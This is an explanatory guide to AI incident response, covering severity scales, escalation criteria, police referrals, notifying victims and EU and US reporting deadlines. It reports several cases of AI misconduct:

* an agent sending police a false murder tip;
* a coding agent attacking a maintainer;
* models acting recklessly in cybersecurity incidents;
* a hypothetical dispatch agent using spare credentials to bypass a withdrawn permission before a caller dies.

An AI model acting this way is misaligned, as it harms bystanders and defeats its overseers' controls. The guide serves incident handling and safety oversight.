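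Averages are especially likely to hide harm that is rare but grave. Suppose a team rates two incidents from 1 to 5 on each of the eight dimensions. In one, a wrong answer caused a customer's death, and the team has since fixed the fault. In the other, the assistant greets every user rudely. The two incidents could have similar average scores because the second affects more people and is still happening.

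| Dimension | One fatal answer | Rude greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 5 | 1 |
| Harm possible | 5 | 2 |
| People affected | 1 | 5 |
| Reversibility | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerability | 3 | 3 |
| Acted or only spoke | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 1 | 5 |
| Still happening | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | **2.75** | **2.88** |

The greeting gets a higher severity score than the death. A heavier weight on harm would reverse this order, but enough mild scores can still outweigh a grave one unless the weight on harm is so large that the other dimensions hardly count. Averaging over answers has the same effect. If a dangerous answer scores 100 and a good one 0, a system that gives dangerous answers 0.05% of the time has a mean score of 0.05. A formatting fault that scores 1 and appears in one in ten answers gives a mean of 0.1, so it looks twice as bad.

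A matrix avoids this because the team sets the rating in each cell by hand. The usual matrix has one axis for harm and one for the number of people affected. Adding many more dimensions is impractical, since eight dimensions with five values each would need 390,625 cells.

The third method is to let the worst dimension set the level. This fails if any of the eight dimensions can set it, because both incidents above would get a 5. It works if only harm can set the level, but then it misses incidents that do moderate damage in many ways at once. Gomez and colleagues found this problem in two cases, a wave of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots. Both scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but didn't reach 4 in any, although regulators clearly treated them as severe.

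The best compromise when rating an incident is to base the level on the worst harm and allow other dimensions to raise it by one step. For comparing many past incidents, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that uses ordinal ratings directly and needs no precise estimates.

### A five-level scale

The five grades in the table below follow MIT's, and the automatic triggers at level 5 come from Gomez and colleagues. The one-hour and 24-hour limits come from Microsoft, which aims to reduce active harm within the first hour and to widen its analysis and defences over the next day. The other time limits are judgement calls, and nobody has tested the scale as a whole. Level 5 is the most severe here, whereas many software companies use 1 for the worst incidents.

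| Level | Criteria (any one is enough) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Critical | Someone has died or is in immediate danger of death; the model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen its weights; its developer has lost control of it | Call the commander, a senior executive and the legal team at once. Stop the harm within an hour, even if the whole service has to go offline |
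| 4 Severe | Serious injury; permanent loss that a person or business will struggle to recover from; a level 5 outcome was possible | Call the commander at once, day or night. Contain within an hour and search the logs within 24 hours |
| 3 Significant | Harm that takes outside help to repair but does no lasting damage; a level 4 outcome was possible | The engineer on call starts within an hour and contains the problem the same day |
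| 2 Minor | Inconvenience or a small loss that users can put right themselves; a level 3 outcome was possible | Start on the next working day |
| 1 Negligible | No harm, and nothing worse than inconvenience was possible | Log it and review all such cases together every month |

If luck or an alert person prevented an outcome, the team rates it one level lower than if it had happened. If a tested safeguard prevented it, the team rates it two levels lower. When the team doesn't yet know a fact, it assumes the worst credible answer.

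An incident moves up one level if it has reached more than a tenth of users, if its victims are especially vulnerable, or if it does harm of the same grade in several categories. It moves up only one level even if more than one of these conditions applies. These conditions never raise an incident from level 4 to level 5, because the top level would soon fill up with incidents that endanger nobody's life. If the system acts without approval, fails often or is still causing harm, the level stays the same but the team works to the time limit of the level above.

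### Three cases

**Wrong medical advice.** The pharmacy's assistant tells a customer on blood thinners that ibuprofen is fine, but the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. The customer is well, as far as anyone knows, but could have died, and only luck prevented it, so the incident starts at level 4. Within the hour, the team routes all questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist.

The log search then finds 1,000 such answers, to 1,000 people, among 2 million answers over twenty days. If 20,000 of the 2 million were about combining medicines, the assistant got one in twenty of those wrong, and without the restriction it would have misled another 50 people a day. The low overall rate of 0.05% is therefore not a reason to lower the incident to level 2. The level also stays at 4 after containment, because the 1,000 customers still have the advice and may be taking the tablets.

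The review of those answers may change the level. If a customer is hospitalized with serious bleeding, the level stays at 4 but is now based on actual harm. A death would raise it to 5. If pharmacists read all 1,000 answers and find that only the first was dangerous and the rest just warned people against harmless vitamins, the team should warn the customer who received the dangerous answer and can then lower the incident to level 2.

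OWASP describes an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache as an order to delete the root directory. The agent has valid permissions, so the deletion doesn't look like a break-in. If such an agent wiped an online shop's live database and nobody knew whether the backups had survived, the team would assume the loss was permanent and initially rate the incident level 4.

Two hours later an engineer finds a backup that is six hours old. The shop can rebuild the missing orders from payment records with the team's help, so the incident drops to level 3. Then someone notices that the agent has the same permissions at all 300 other customers that use it. A permanent loss was possible at each of them, which is level 3, and the number of customers exposed raises the incident to level 4 until the team removes those permissions. If the first customer had been a clinic whose doctors could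 no longer see patients' allergies, the incident would have started at level 5.

**A near miss.** An assistant that drafts prescriptions writes one for a child with ten times the right dose of an opioid painkiller. A pharmacist notices the odd number and corrects it. No one is hurt, but the child could have died and the pharmacist's alertness prevented it, so the incident is level 4. The team then learns that the pharmacist was following a mandatory check of dose against body weight, which the pharmacy regularly tests with planted errors. The level drops to 3 because a tested safeguard caught the error.

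The log search finds twelve such drafts, but the pharmacy recorded only eleven corrections. A family may have the twelfth prescription uncorrected, so the incident goes to level 5 until someone reaches them. If the child has not taken the medicine, the incident returns to level 4. It shouldn't go back to 3, because the safeguard has now failed in one of twelve cases.

### Raising and lowering the level

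Anyone on the response team should be able to raise an incident's severity level on a credible report, without proof of the cause. Lowering it requires the commander's agreement and evidence about the particular fact that set the level, such as a restored backup or a completed review of the system's answers. A lack of new complaints does not count as such evidence.

Containment lowers the severity level only if it removes all the danger, including danger from what the system has already said or done. Harm that has already happened still counts. The team should reassess the level after the first hour, after a day and when the log search ends, and record the time and reason for each change. The current level guides the response, but the highest level that the evidence supported should determine who reviews the incident afterwards, so that near misses still get attention once they are over.

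### A stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues asked whether formal criteria pick out the incidents that deserve attention. They compared AI regulation with rules from public health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation, and reduced 27 candidate dimensions to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Does existing law exclude the incident, as it may for military systems?
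3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 or 5 of five?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
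8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The framework is meant for international coordination. "Escalate" means that countries need to act together, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the facts to see when the result would change.

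| Incident | Result | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met an immediate trigger |
| Users made sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe only when assessed as a group |
| Exposed database of an agent platform, Moltbook | Alert | Little harm done, much possible |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe only when assessed as a group |
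| A coding agent publicly attacked a maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Unknown operator and model |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | Role of AI unconfirmed |
| Military AI that selected targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian influence campaigns with generated news | Escalate | Shared pattern, several countries, hard to undo |
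| Russian-linked websites planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, several countries, hard to undo |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts, and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events in which AI had an obvious role. They were harder to apply to near misses, psychological harm, and harm that builds up from many small cases.

The test is good at finding weak points in the criteria but can't show how many incidents they would miss in practice. The same team designed the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results, and acknowledges that other assessors might judge differently. The two Russian cases overlap because both include the same record from the AI Incident Database. The escalations for deepfakes and psychological harm are also less reliable than they look. Both depended on a severe rating for the group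 as a whole, but the scale had no rule for combining several moderate scores, so the assessors used their own judgement.

A company also shouldn't discard the same incidents. If its systems flag a violent user and nobody calls the police before a shooting, its own responders should treat that as a level 5 incident, whatever role the AI played.

### Acting before anyone has confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues use the test to identify four design patterns that cause incidents to go undetected. One is waiting for proof of harm. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon, or learn that the model's weights have been stolen, but never see the result because the harm happens elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating without proof when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no single party can see both the danger and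 its effects. The World Health Organization has such a rule for smallpox, which requires countries to report even a single case.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that this kind of rule should cover. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. This is at least level 4 on the five-level scale, since mass death was a possible outcome. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so evidence for a lower rating is harder to find.

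### Thresholds that a team can measure

Legal thresholds are also little help in rating most incidents. The EU's AI Act refers to serious harm to health, but developers have no agreed measure of seriousness. California's law sets exact thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but almost none of the incidents a response team handles will reach them.

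Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers IT failures at financial firms. The thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024):

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of daily transactions, among other conditions |
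| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely breach of regulatory requirements, or likely loss of clients |
| Duration | Longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for critical services |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU member states |
| Data | Losses that hurt the business or its compliance, or a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss |
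| Cost | More than €100,000 |

An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets two of these thresholds. A malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss is enough by itself. The percentages make the rule work for small firms, and the absolute number means a very large bank can't dismiss 100,000 affected customers as a small share.

This design suits silent AI failures fairly well because it measures duration from when the incident began, not from its discovery. A failure that stays hidden for 4.2 days, the average that Paul and Nandy found, has passed the 24-hour mark before anyone notices it. Repeated complaints from different customers would then meet a second threshold. The pharmacy's 1,000 wrong answers could therefore count as major under a rule like DORA's, even though they affected far fewer than 100,000 people. But none of the thresholds directly measures injury, so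 an AI team can borrow little beyond their form.

### Grouping incidents with a shared cause

The third pattern is assessing every incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. A team that rated these images one by one might give each a 2 or 3, and would never assign the severity that all of them together warranted.

Under DORA, smaller incidents count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms must check for such groups every month. For example, three failures that cost €40,000 each would together exceed the cost threshold, even though none would alone.

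AI teams that don't yet know the root cause can group incidents provisionally by shared component, as they do with complaints. Gomez and colleagues allow incidents to be linked by a technical fault, a capability of the model, or the context of use. A shared habit of the model can also connect incidents that look unrelated. Anthropic found two such habits across its cybersecurity incidents: a tendency to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It had already described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models. Teams can use a monthly review of level 1 and 2 cases to notice when a mild habit is getting worse.

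### Harm that never stops

The last pattern is to treat every problem as an event with a beginning and an end. Every week, some users of any popular chatbot will be in a mental health crisis, and some replies will make matters worse. A team would be responding constantly if it always counted this as an incident, and not at all if it never did. Gomez and colleagues propose following the example of banks, which accept a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. The team should escalate when the rate, severity or distribution of the harm changes unusually.

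Before rating severity, developers have to agree on what they are counting. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI for a figure of 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI for a figure of 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning or intent alone. Both figures date from October 2025, but they can't both be right as described, because the first group should include everyone in the second and yet is smaller.

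Mengesha and colleagues also show why a team needs to measure harm per use separately from growth in use. They estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. Conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

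These numbers are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and much of the improvement comes from OpenAI's own measurements of its newer models. Given their estimate of the uncertainty, they find a 58.6% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose. The remaining 31.6% covers cases where the trend is too unclear to classify.

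A team in this position needs one alarm for the rate and another for the total. An alarm on the rate alone would not have gone off in 2025. Each alarm should compare new figures with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous week, because a rise of 2% a week is too small to notice from one week to the next but would double the harm in 35 weeks. If a product normally causes 100 bad cases a week, chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way, so it will rarely set off an alarm at 130.

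### The cost of escalating too much

Microsoft advises its responders that an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. If a late response to a grave incident does harm *L* and an unnecessary escalation does harm *C*, escalating does less harm on average whenever the probability that the incident is grave exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a late response is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation, that threshold is about 1%.

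The argument holds only if the hundredth needless call does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful. The pharmacy usually gets two complaints a week about doses. If each one starts at level 4, the commander will get about 100 calls a year, most of them about customers who misread a label, and will start to answer more slowly. A pharmacist who can review each complaint within fifteen minutes would prevent most of those calls at little risk.

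Formal classification also takes time. In its account of a public consultation on the DORA rules, the European Commission notes that many respondents found the classification too complex and complained that reporting made it harder to handle incidents. These firms would have to do the work, so they had an interest in lighter rules, but a scale that takes an hour to apply can't help responders in the first hour of an incident.

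High ratings can also lead to drastic measures. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may shut down entire systems unnecessarily when they cannot see how far an incident extends. Better logs fix this problem. Teams that rate incidents lower to avoid such shutdowns will sooner or later leave a dangerous system running.

### Whether raters agree

Two responders may well give the same incident different severity levels. The best data come from software security, where CVSS is used to score the severity of flaws. Wunder and colleagues had 196 CVSS users rate common types of flaw and found that they disagreed on several of the scale's components. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity. Each person rated only four flaws, so if the 68% counts people who changed at least one rating, about one rating in four changed. The wording of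 the scale explained more of the inconsistency than the raters' experience did, and 30% had never read the documentation. Although 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

There is less evidence on AI incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, two coders independently labelled 150 cases. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and on which cases were among the worst. Two annotators in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 when they labelled how organisations had responded to incidents. People may find it easier to agree on what happened than on how bad it was, but the two studies are too different to prove this.

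Language models now do some of this rating. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) presented a proof-of-concept tool that rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database. MIT says its current model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, but that agreement could still be low if experts often disagree. MIT's model also rates each incident separately, so it misses harm that builds up over many incidents.

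Even experts who agree with each other can be wrong about which risks to expect. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks with a ranking from incident data and finds a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement between the rankings could be due to chance. The experts ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, first and misinformation thirteenth. In the incident data, prompt injection came twelfth and misinformation second. Reported incidents are a biased sample, and a common risk is not necessarily a severe one, but a triage team of security specialists should take care not to underrate wrong answers that involve no attack.

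In an afternoon, a team can measure how consistently it rates severity. Two people separately rate twenty past incidents, using only the facts available in the first hour, and then compare their ratings. Where the ratings differ by more than one level, Wunder and colleagues' findings suggest rewriting the criterion before retraining the people.

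## When people are in danger, and who must be told by when

When a user tells a chatbot about a plan to commit suicide or kill someone, the team has an emergency even if the model answered well and nothing in the system needs fixing. Someone has to judge, usually from text alone, whether a person is about to be hurt and who could prevent it.

### From a flagged conversation to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of danger in ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools flag possible cases, and trained staff review them along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural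 experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Human review can handle only a small part of the problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million users it had at the time. At five minutes per person, reading their conversations would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. Nearly everyone in this group receives only the automatic reply.

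For a suicidal user, that reply should offer a crisis line in their country, encourage them to contact someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, direct them to emergency services. OpenAI says ChatGPT does all of these. The company's stated test for calling the police covers only harm to others. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but not the conversation itself. In April 2026 the company was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact.

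Threats against others call for different measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises changes that OpenAI announced on October 30. ChatGPT will give more guarded answers after warning signs in recent chats. It will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat makes sense when someone keeps asking how a past attacker got his weapons, but it would be a poor way to treat a suicidal user, who may have told nobody else.

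Abuse is harder, because the obvious person to alert may be the abuser. If a child describes violence at home, an automatic message to the parents could make it worse, so a reviewer should rule out that risk before any alert goes out. In the United States, federal law requires providers to report sexual abuse images of children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, or nearly 4,900 a week.

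A business that builds on another company's model has to agree with that company in advance on who will respond when someone may be in danger. If a customer asks a pharmacy's AI assistant how many tablets would be fatal, the pharmacy may know the customer's name and address, while the model's provider may see only an anonymous request. But the provider probably has better classifiers and more experienced reviewers. Unless the contract says who acts on a flag and includes a phone number that someone answers at night, each company may assume that the other has acted.

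### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its monitoring tools had flagged chats describing gun violence, and staff had debated whether to contact the police, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the chats, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. Some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

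O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the company's reviewers had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral. OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever telling a chatbot the target, means and timing of an attack. It would refer the same account under the new criteria.

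The ban did little. OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed a second account, which the company found only after the police released the suspect's name. A ban without a referral is an odd compromise in a case like this. The company treats the conversation as serious but alerts nobody who could check on the person, and it can no longer see what they do next unless they return and it notices. O'Leary says the work on new criteria took place several months before the letter, but doesn't mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. Any team that loosens a referral threshold should recheck its recent closed cases against the new one that same week.

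OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated tools. The Next Web (2026) noted in April that the company could reverse all of this at any time, and that no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, quotes the province's attorney general as saying the company would not hand over the chats. The attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Without the chats, the province cannot judge whether the June 2025 decision was a reasonable reading of an ambiguous case or a plain mistake.

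### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

The case for referring more people is that a provider may have the one piece of information the police lack. After the shooting, Canadian police said officers had been to the suspect's home several times over mental health concerns. Chats about gun violence might have meant more to those officers than to a reviewer who knew nothing about the household. No one can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

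The first argument against reporting users to the police is that false reports could far outnumber real ones. Suppose that 80 of 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 72 people who are planning attacks and about 800,000 who are not. If reviewers then recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly refer one in a thousand of the rest, the police would receive about 65 real reports and 800 false ones every week. These inputs are invented, and they assume reviewers are more accurate than they are likely to be.

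Twelve false reports for each real one would be acceptable if a report led only to a tactful phone call, but that ratio is harder to justify if armed officers turn up at the home of a frightened teenager. Edelson quotes OpenAI itself as warning that unannounced visits could cause "distress" to a young person. More referrals also mean that more staff read more private conversations, including those of novelists and of people who are angry but harmless. Some users will stop confiding in the chatbot, which then can't point them to help. In a country where the police persecute dissidents or gay people, a referral may itself be the greatest danger to the user.

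US law lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to look for such emergencies. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly, though it is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

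OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. The total doesn't show whether the threshold for referral is now too high or too low. That would require knowing how many referrals the police found credible, what happened to the people who turned out to be harmless, and how many attackers passed through review without a referral. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, is supposed to include data and anonymised examples.

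A lower threshold for referral is easier to defend if a company can call someone other than the police. A crisis team or a trusted contact can check on a person at much less risk. Reviewers should decide separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer the case, and write down their reasons for both decisions. A second person who had no part in the first decision should reread a sample of the cases that fell just short of referral.

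### Finding and telling an agent's victims

An agent's victims may not know that it exists, so the team has to find them. In one small example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and it left the name and contact fields empty. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but did not prohibit sending an ordinary form. Anthropic saw the same kind of behaviour in two public evaluations and in internal use.

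The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, though the gap was actually 81 days. Fortune does not give the date Anthropic discovered the tip, so readers can't tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notification. Better log searches speed up detection, while prompt notification depends on whether somebody has the job of telling outsiders. Teams should record and publish how long each step took.

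The team starts its search for victims with the tool logs. For each outside system that the agent contacted, the team lists what the agent sent, changed, copied or created, and identifies the system's owner. It can often find a contact address in the domain's registration record or a published security contact. If nobody answers, the national computer emergency team can usually pass the message on. Some of the people affected will not own any of these systems, such as customers whose records were in a copied database or a detective who has spent a day on a false lead.

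A useful notice lets the recipient check what happened without trusting the sender. It gives network addresses, account names, exact times with the time zone, and the text of anything the agent submitted. It should also list any data the team still holds and what the recipient needs to do, such as replacing a password. An unexpected email about a break-in looks like a scam, so the notice should include a phone number the recipient can find independently on the company's website.

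Victims should hear about an incident before the public does, though not necessarily long before. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police two days before it published its report. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. There can also be good reasons to publish before every victim has been notified. When Anthropic first described its cybersecurity incidents in July, it had not reached every organisation concerned. By September it had notified all of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Waiting until then to publish would have delayed a warning that other laboratories could use.

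### What the reporting laws require

A company's duty to tell a regulator depends on what kind of company it is, and is separate from its duty to tell a victim. The four texts that matter most for AI incidents cover different companies. The two American laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>.

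| Text | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | When the clock starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
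| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of model weights | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
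| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |

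The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums, and the provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

Article 73 has little practical effect in December 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and emergency dispatch, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but the postponed chapter determines which systems count as high-risk, so the article has almost nothing to apply to until those dates. Legislators have already moved the dates once, so a team should check the current text before relying on them.

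The code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out a binding duty in Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers that haven't signed the code still have this duty, but the code's timetable doesn't apply to them.

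California's law is the easiest to misread. Its thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage only define a "catastrophic risk", although many summaries give the impression that nothing smaller counts. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
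- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- The model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

One injured person is therefore enough in the first and third cases, and the fourth requires no injury. The law has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* mentions that the company has called for changes to it. New York's act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

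Congress has passed no equivalent, but the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force formed in October 2026, has told AI companies that notifying the government of security incidents is "not optional" (Slashdot, quoting Axios). As an incentive, the task force is urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A company should treat the task force's statement as strong political pressure and ask its lawyers what legal authority is behind it.

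### One death under four sets of rules

Suppose an ambulance dispatch centre in Portugal uses an AI agent to rank emergency calls. A software supplier built the agent on a frontier model from a large American developer, which has signed the EU code and also operates in New York. It is January 2028, when all four texts should apply.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Friday, January 14 | A caller dies after a long wait. Nobody suspects the agent |
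| Monday, January 17 | A dispatcher sees that the agent moved the call down the queue after a supervisor had withdrawn its permission to do so. The centre immediately tells the supplier, then the Portuguese authority |
| Tuesday, January 18, 10:00 | The developer receives the logs and sees that the model used a second set of credentials to get round the restriction |
| Wednesday, January 19, 10:00 | **California, 24 hours:** the developer must have warned a suitable authority if callers are still in imminent danger |
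| Friday, January 21, 10:00 | **New York, 72 hours:** the developer's report is due |
| Thursday, January 27 | **Article 73, 10 days:** the supplier's report is due |
| Friday, January 28 | **Code of practice, 10 days:** the developer's first report is due |
| Wednesday, February 2 | **California, 15 days:** the developer's full report is due |

The supplier shouldn't count on having until January 27, because it must report sooner if it suspects that the agent contributed to the death, and it suspects this by January 18. An authority might also argue that the centre became aware of the incident on the day of the death, which would move the outer limit to January 24. The simplest plan is for both companies to file everything by January 21. After that, the code requires the developer to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days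 of resolving it.

Small changes to the facts can change whether a death must be reported. If the agent had misjudged the call without evading any restriction, it would be hard to say that anyone had lost control of it, and neither American law would then require a report of the caller's death. Both European texts would still apply. If a customer died after following the pharmacy assistant's advice, the pharmacy would probably have no duty under Article 73, because the assistant is probably not a high-risk system unless it counts as a medical device. The model's developer may have a duty under Article 55, but only if somebody tells it about the death. The death could easily go unreported to any AI regulator, so the pharmacy has good reason to put a duty to inform the developer into its contract.

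### Filing before the cause is known

All of these deadlines can pass long before an investigation ends, and the texts allow for this. Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report followed by a complete one. California lets developers amend their reports, and the code leaves root cause analysis for later reports. Being unable to explain the behaviour yet is therefore not a good reason to delay the first report.

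California's report has the shortest list of contents. It asks for the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A first report that also covers who was harmed, what the team has done to contain the problem and when the next update will come should serve for most authorities. For the dispatch case, the supplier might write:

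> On January 14, 2028, a caller died after our dispatch agent lowered the priority of the call. We learned of this on January 17. Logs show that the agent made the change after a supervisor had withdrawn its permission. We do not know why it did so, or whether an earlier ambulance would have saved the caller. We have switched the agent off at all 14 sites and are checking every call it ranked since January 1. We will send an update by January 28.

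Each sentence gives an observation, an action or an open question, and none offers a theory about the cause. "The model hallucinated" would be a guess. The agent's own explanation would also be a guess, and the report should label it as model output if it includes it. The team can't say "No other callers were harmed" until it has finished checking. "We have found no other cases so far, after reviewing 40% of the calls" is better because the reader can see how much the team has checked.

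One person should keep a single dated list of facts and draw every report from it. Otherwise the supplier may tell authorities in Lisbon that it learned of the death on Monday while the developer tells those in Sacramento that it was Tuesday, and both will have to explain the difference. When a fact changes, that person corrects the list and then every report that used the fact.

Until the supplier has informed the authorities, Article 73 also forbids it to investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The team can still switch the agent off, but it must work on a copy if it wants to edit the prompt to see whether the behaviour goes away.

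## What to preserve so that a failure can be run again

Working on a copy helps only if the copy contains everything that shaped the failed answer. For ordinary software, that usually means the code, the settings and the input. These are not enough for an AI system, and Japan's AI Safety Institute names low reproducibility as an obstacle to finding causes. A team has to know why answers vary before it can decide what to save.

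### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The most familiar source of variation between runs is random sampling. A team can try to control it with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random picks, but on a shared service a seed doesn't guarantee the same output. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, is drafting a standard for calls to AI models. Its draft, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

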